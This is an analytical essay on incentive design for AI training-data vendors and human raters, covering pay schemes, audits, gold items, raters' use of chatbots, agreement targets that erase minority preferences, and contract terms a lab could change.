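Payment per accepted task is a weak incentive for careful work by itself. Even when the lab checks every label and pays only for good ones, the hasty vendor earns more than twice as much as the careful one, because haste saves 40 cents on every label and loses a dollar only on the bad ones. Labs can cheaply run automatic checks on every task for a training environment, but a vendor can still save money by leaving faults that those checks don't cover.

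Rejecting whole batches works much better. If the lab checks 100 labels, it rejects the careful batch about 1% of the time and accepts the hasty one less than 1% of the time. But the vendor can also use the pass mark to work out how careless it can be. Suppose it can reduce its error rate to 8% by spending $0.72 a label. If the lab checks 1,000 labels from a very large batch and tolerates 10% errors, this work passes about 99% of the time. The vendor makes a profit of $270 per 1,000 labels, compared with $200 for careful work.

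The vendor has the same problem with its raters. Say it pays them $0.80 a label, and careful work takes two minutes while hasty work takes one. A careful rater earns $24 an hour and a hasty one $48. If the vendor checks 10% of labels, it would have to fine raters about $23 for each error it found to remove the advantage of hurrying. That is nearly an hour's pay for a careful rater. The vendor can't easily fine freelancers that much, but it can close their accounts. Careful raters face this threat too, because in this example they still get caught in an error about every seven hours.

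Some rejections aren't the rater's fault. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) cites a finding that 94% of crowd workers had had work rejected or gone unpaid, often because of unclear instructions. With a flat price, raters also earn the same for an item however long it takes. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) compares ways of matching pay to effort, including pricing each image separately and paying a bonus afterwards. Either could give raters less reason to skimp on long items.

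### A mark-up on every minute

If the lab instead pays by the hour, with a 35% mark-up on raters' pay of $24 an hour, the vendor earns $0.28 on a careful label that takes two minutes and $0.14 on a hasty one that takes one minute. The vendor therefore prefers careful work. But it earns $0.56 per label from a rater who takes four minutes and makes just as many errors as one who takes two.

In the US federal purchasing rules (FAR), *16.601 Time-and-materials contracts* warns that an hourly contract offers "no positive profit incentive" for controlling costs or using labour efficiently. Officials must monitor the contractor's work and set a ceiling price, which the contractor exceeds at its own risk. They may use such a contract only when they can't accurately estimate the length or cost of the work. Under FAR, they should also avoid using one for long after experience has made firmer pricing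 possible.

A time limit on hourly work brings back the pressure to hurry, which may have happened at Sama. Recorded hours can also understate the time worked, since some of Mercor's experts switched off the timer to seem faster.

I think a lab should often accept some wasted time when the work is hard to judge. The federal rules focus on cost, but a lab that buys subtle judgements may lose more from rushed work than from slow work. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite Laffont and Tirole, who argue that concern about quality helps explain why buyers cover a supplier's costs instead of fixing a price.

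### Experiments with bonuses and gold items

In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho and Suri (2015) ran randomised experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and found that bonuses for good work raised quality only on tasks where extra effort could produce a better result. A rater who reads a page twice will probably find more spelling mistakes, but a rater with no medical training won't judge a drug dose much better by trying harder.

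*Qualitative Framing of Financial Incentives* (2016) found a similar difference between easy and hard items when 1,135 workers on the same marketplace labelled emotions under different incentive schemes. The schemes made no significant difference on easy items. On hard items, one scheme produced more agreement than any other, though one of the comparisons only just reached statistical significance. The study also derived the "correct" emotion from the workers' pooled labels, so that scheme may partly have made people better at matching the majority.

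Gold items are better at separating careful raters from careless ones when raters can't recognise them. Liu, Cai and colleagues tested two kinds on 90 people hired through the research platform Prolific (*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, 2025). One kind contained an explicit instruction, such as to choose the first option. The other looked like an ordinary pair of answers, but one answer was clearly better. For both kinds, people who got every gold item right were more accurate on the remaining items than people who missed one, and the gap was larger with the ordinary-looking pairs.

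The experiment offered a bonus with both kinds of item, so it doesn't show that a bonus made anyone more careful. It also used a model to find pairs with an obvious winner, which makes scoring fair, but a rater can pass such items and still guess on close calls. The paper's theory also supports the worry about pass marks, because as the company measures more precisely, a self-interested rater can move closer to the minimum with little risk of losing the bonus.

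*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models preference raters as agents of the lab. In the model, a rater judges a share $\eta$ of items carefully and picks at random on the rest. The lab can't see $\eta$, so it compares the rater's choices with an expert's. Both this paper and the gold-item study have a co-author at Meta.

This works badly when good judges disagree. Suppose people split 75–25 on a typical pair, and the rater and the expert each make their own judgement. Their chance of agreeing is

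$$\tfrac{1}{2} + 2\eta(0.75-0.5)(0.75-0.5)$$

A rater who is careful 95% of the time agrees with the expert on 61.9% of pairs, and one who is careful 80% of the time agrees on 60%. A lab that measured only agreement with the expert would need thousands of checks to tell the two raters apart reliably. Liu and colleagues estimate that even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 checks per rater on three of four real datasets.

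One proposed check is to show raters some of the same pairs twice. If a careful rater repeats a choice 95% of the time, the two raters in the example would repeat their own choices on 92.8% and 86% of pairs, a much larger gap. The method costs little and doesn't penalise unusual opinions, but a rater who always chooses the longer answer would get a perfect score.

The paper also compares a pass-or-fail bonus with one that rises steadily with measured quality. If the lab quadruples its checks, the loss from imperfect monitoring falls by about three-quarters with the rising bonus and by just over half with the pass-or-fail one. In these models the lab pays the rater directly. A lab that buys from a vendor can set the rater's bonus only if the contract allows it.

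### Raters who use AI

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) estimated that workers on Mechanical Turk used a language model for 33% to 46% of their summaries of medical abstracts. It combined keystroke records with software that detects AI text. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) estimated about 30% for another summary task. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. Both studies are now old and tested individual crowd workers, so the rate among vendors' raters could be very different today.

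The AI-assisted summaries in the second study were good but resembled one another. Checking a sample for errors wouldn't reveal that problem. If a rater can get a label from a chatbot for five cents' worth of effort, and its error rate is the same 5% as for careful work, a penalty for errors won't make the rater do the work personally, however large it is.

Vendors also give raters AI drafts to correct. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on why it costs more to motivate people to check an AI's work as the AI becomes more reliable. Suppose checking a draft takes 40 cents' worth of effort and always finds any error. If the AI is wrong on 10% of items, a rater paid only for correct answers needs at least $4 per correct answer to make checking worthwhile. If it is wrong on 1%, the rater needs at least $40, and the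 employer pays that on nearly every item.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that no payment rule based only on accuracy avoids this problem. They propose planting errors in a small share of drafts and paying a bonus for correcting them. In the example, planting errors in 5% of drafts with an $8 bonus would motivate checking however good the AI is, at an average cost of 40 cents an item. Raters must not be able to recognise the planted errors. The theory concerns individual workers, so a vendor would have to pass the bonus on to them.

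### A test of four annotation companies

The best vendor-level evidence comes from *Quality Assured* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2024), a medical imaging study in which four annotation companies and Mechanical Turk workers outlined surgical instruments in video frames. The study collected 57,648 outlined images from 924 annotators, and 34 checkers at the companies reviewed their colleagues' work. About 20% of the Mechanical Turk images were spam, but none of the companies' images were. The companies charged 24.5% to 81.5% of the Mechanical Turk price.

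The companies' own second check added little. With detailed instructions, it made no difference to the typical image at two companies and improved quality by less than 2% at the other two. Most severe errors remained. Better instructions helped much more. The shortest had 168 words, and the longest had 961 words and pictures. *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (2022) also found that longer text alone helped little or not at all, but adding pictures cut severe errors by 34.4% at a typical company and by 13.6% on Mechanical Turk.

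Neither study varied how the companies were paid, and outlining a surgical instrument is very different from choosing between two essays. Still, the results suggest that a lab shouldn't assume a second review is worth its price, because a checker who works from the same vague instructions as the annotator can approve the annotator's mistakes.

### When agreement removes disagreement

A vendor can meet an agreement target by dismissing raters with minority preferences, without making anyone more careful. Suppose all raters agree on 80% of pairs of answers. On the other 20%, which involve emotional problems, 70% of raters always prefer the blunt answer and 30% the gentle one. A rater who prefers blunt answers will match a random colleague on about 94% of all pairs, and one who prefers gentle answers on about 86%. If the vendor dismisses everyone below 90%, only the raters who prefer blunt answers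 remain. Agreement rises to 100%, and the lab receives data that no longer shows that some raters preferred gentle answers.

A bonus for agreement can have the same effect without any dismissals, because raters in the minority will learn to guess the majority's answer.

Dataset builders often remove disagreement. *Omni-Reward* (2025) dropped 15% of its samples because its annotators, a small group of PhD students, couldn't agree on a preferred answer. This is easier to defend there than for general preference data, since the annotators were applying written criteria. According to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), OpenAI selected annotators for GPT-3 who had a high rate of agreement with one another (76%), while Anthropic's researchers observed 63% among theirs. Anthropic's rate may be lower because the tasks differed or because it kept more honest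 disagreement, so it doesn't necessarily mean worse data.

Models can also represent people with unusual views poorly, even after their labels have been collected. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) studied models that predict each annotator's own answers. The models were more accurate for annotators who agreed with others, and having more examples from a particular annotator made no significant difference. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a lab can't fix the problem just by buying more labels from the few dissenters it has kept.

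A lab is sometimes right to insist on agreement. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes the roles that raters can play, and the table applies those distinctions to agreement targets.

| What the lab wants from raters | Example of a question | Does agreement show quality? |
|---|---|---|
| To apply the lab's own policy | Which answer fits company policy better? | Yes, especially agreement with the lab's own answers |
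| To establish a fact | Is this answer true? | Usually, if the raters know the subject |
| To show what a population prefers | Which answer do you like more? | No |
| To decide on the public's behalf | Should the system be able to write this? | No |

If a lab's policy bars a chatbot from recommending drug doses, a rater who rewards an answer for recommending one has made a mistake, even if the rater has good reasons to dislike the policy, because the lab wants its rule applied consistently. Which of two answers is kinder is a matter of opinion, and the lab needs raters with different opinions to judge it.

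Coyne recommends dividing the work into separate questions and treating each according to the raters' role. A statement of work could set a 95% agreement target for the policy question and none for the preference question. The statement should still require a test of attention. *DARC* (2026), for example, deliberately recruited annotators with different preferences and treated their disagreement as useful information, but also mixed in gold items and attention checks.

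### Vendors with one very large customer

Dependence on a customer can make a vendor both more careful and less honest. Suppose a vendor expects $10 million in future profit from one lab, then discovers that some raters pasted chatbot answers into a batch it has already delivered. If it tells the lab, there is a 10% chance that the lab will leave, for an expected loss of $1 million. If it keeps quiet, there is a 15% chance that the lab will find out, and a 50% chance that the lab will then leave, so the expected loss is lower, at $750,000.

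The vendor would have spent $200,000 on a check that prevented this, but not for a customer worth $100,000. The large customer therefore gets better prevention, but it may hear less about faults once they occur. If it reliably forgave faults that the vendor reported early, and its chance of leaving after such a report fell from 10% to 5%, reporting a fault would cost the vendor less than hiding it.

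The vendor may also hesitate to question bad instructions, since it can later point out that it did what the customer asked.

No study seems to compare how openly vendors deal with large and small customers. The closest evidence is *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020), which draws on fieldwork at annotation companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia and 24 interviews with annotators, managers and engineers. The researchers found that clients' demands strongly shaped how annotators interpreted images, and that people largely accepted the imposed categories as natural. The companies employed workers from poor and vulnerable groups, and the researchers had expected power to be especially visible there. Professionals who rate legal answers may be more willing to object, though they also need the next project.

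### Terms a lab could change

Random audits are the cheapest of the obvious remedies when labels have a right answer. Their usefulness depends mainly on the number of labels the lab checks rather than the share, so larger batches cost less per label to audit. If a check costs $2, checking 100 labels adds 20 cents a label to a batch of 1,000 but only 2 cents to a batch of 10,000. The lab should choose the sample after delivery so that the vendor can't put its best raters on those items. It should also let the vendor challenge rejections, since a grader's mistake could get a careful vendor's whole batch rejected.

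**Delayed payment** gives the lab time to find faults that appear only in training. But in the dollar example, holding back 20% of the price wouldn't stop a vendor from rushing, even if the lab found every error. The vendor would risk 20 cents a label to save 40, while a careful vendor would have to wait for its entire profit. Surge's offer to charge only if a model improves puts the whole price at risk, but it covers data that Surge has already made.

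The lab's freedom to leave weakens delayed rewards further. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) shows that exit clauses can make the usual pay-for-performance contracts fail. The paper is about AI services, but data vendors face a similar problem. Suppose a lab promises a $100,000 bonus after four good quarters, and the vendor sees a 20% chance each quarter that the lab will leave and cancel the bonus. Even if its work is perfect, the vendor has only a 41% chance of getting the bonus, so the promise is worth about $41,000. Smaller quarterly bonuses would be more convincing.

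A lab can give the same items to rival vendors and compare their work. This is fairer than a fixed accuracy target because hard items affect every vendor. But the lab still has to judge quality without knowing which vendor did the work, or vendors will compete mainly on price and speed.

**Direct contact with raters** is probably the most neglected remedy. Google's raters, for example, could reach Google only through a comment box. At $24 an hour, paying 20 raters for an hour's call with a researcher costs $480, a trivial sum compared with the cost of 100,000 flawed labels. The lab should pay for that hour and keep the vendor from punishing raters for what they say. Vendors may resist because the lab could get to know their best raters and hire them, and labs may worry about leaks or about being treated as the raters' employer.

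Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another, with strong incentives only for the first. A lab could pay a vendor per accepted item for simple policy labels and employ a small salaried group to write rubrics and investigate difficult cases. One vendor could do both, but it would need separate teams so that nobody had to meet a quota while handling difficult cases.

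Vendors can report disagreement among raters at very little cost, because they already have the individual ratings. A lab can require every rating, not just the majority's choice, and pay the same for items raters disagree on as for items they agree on. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures, recommends reporting confidence intervals, missing ratings and how raters were assigned. With these details, a lab could see whether an agreement score came from thousands of comparisons or a few dozen.

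Paying for honest opinions is harder because there is no known answer to check them against. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older schemes for such judgements, including the Bayesian truth serum. The serum asks people for their own answer and a guess at how others will answer, then rewards answers that prove more common than people predicted. A minority opinion can earn the reward, but the extra question takes time and the rule is hard to explain. Some raters may also answer dishonestly for reasons other than saving effort. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers people who misreport their preferences to influence the model.

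A vendor could pass off careless work as honest disagreement, and an agreement target alone would treat the two the same way, so the lab also needs gold items and repeated pairs. A rater who often disagrees with colleagues but gets the gold items right and makes the same choice when a pair is repeated probably holds a real minority view. A rater who disagrees with colleagues and contradicts their own earlier answers is probably guessing.
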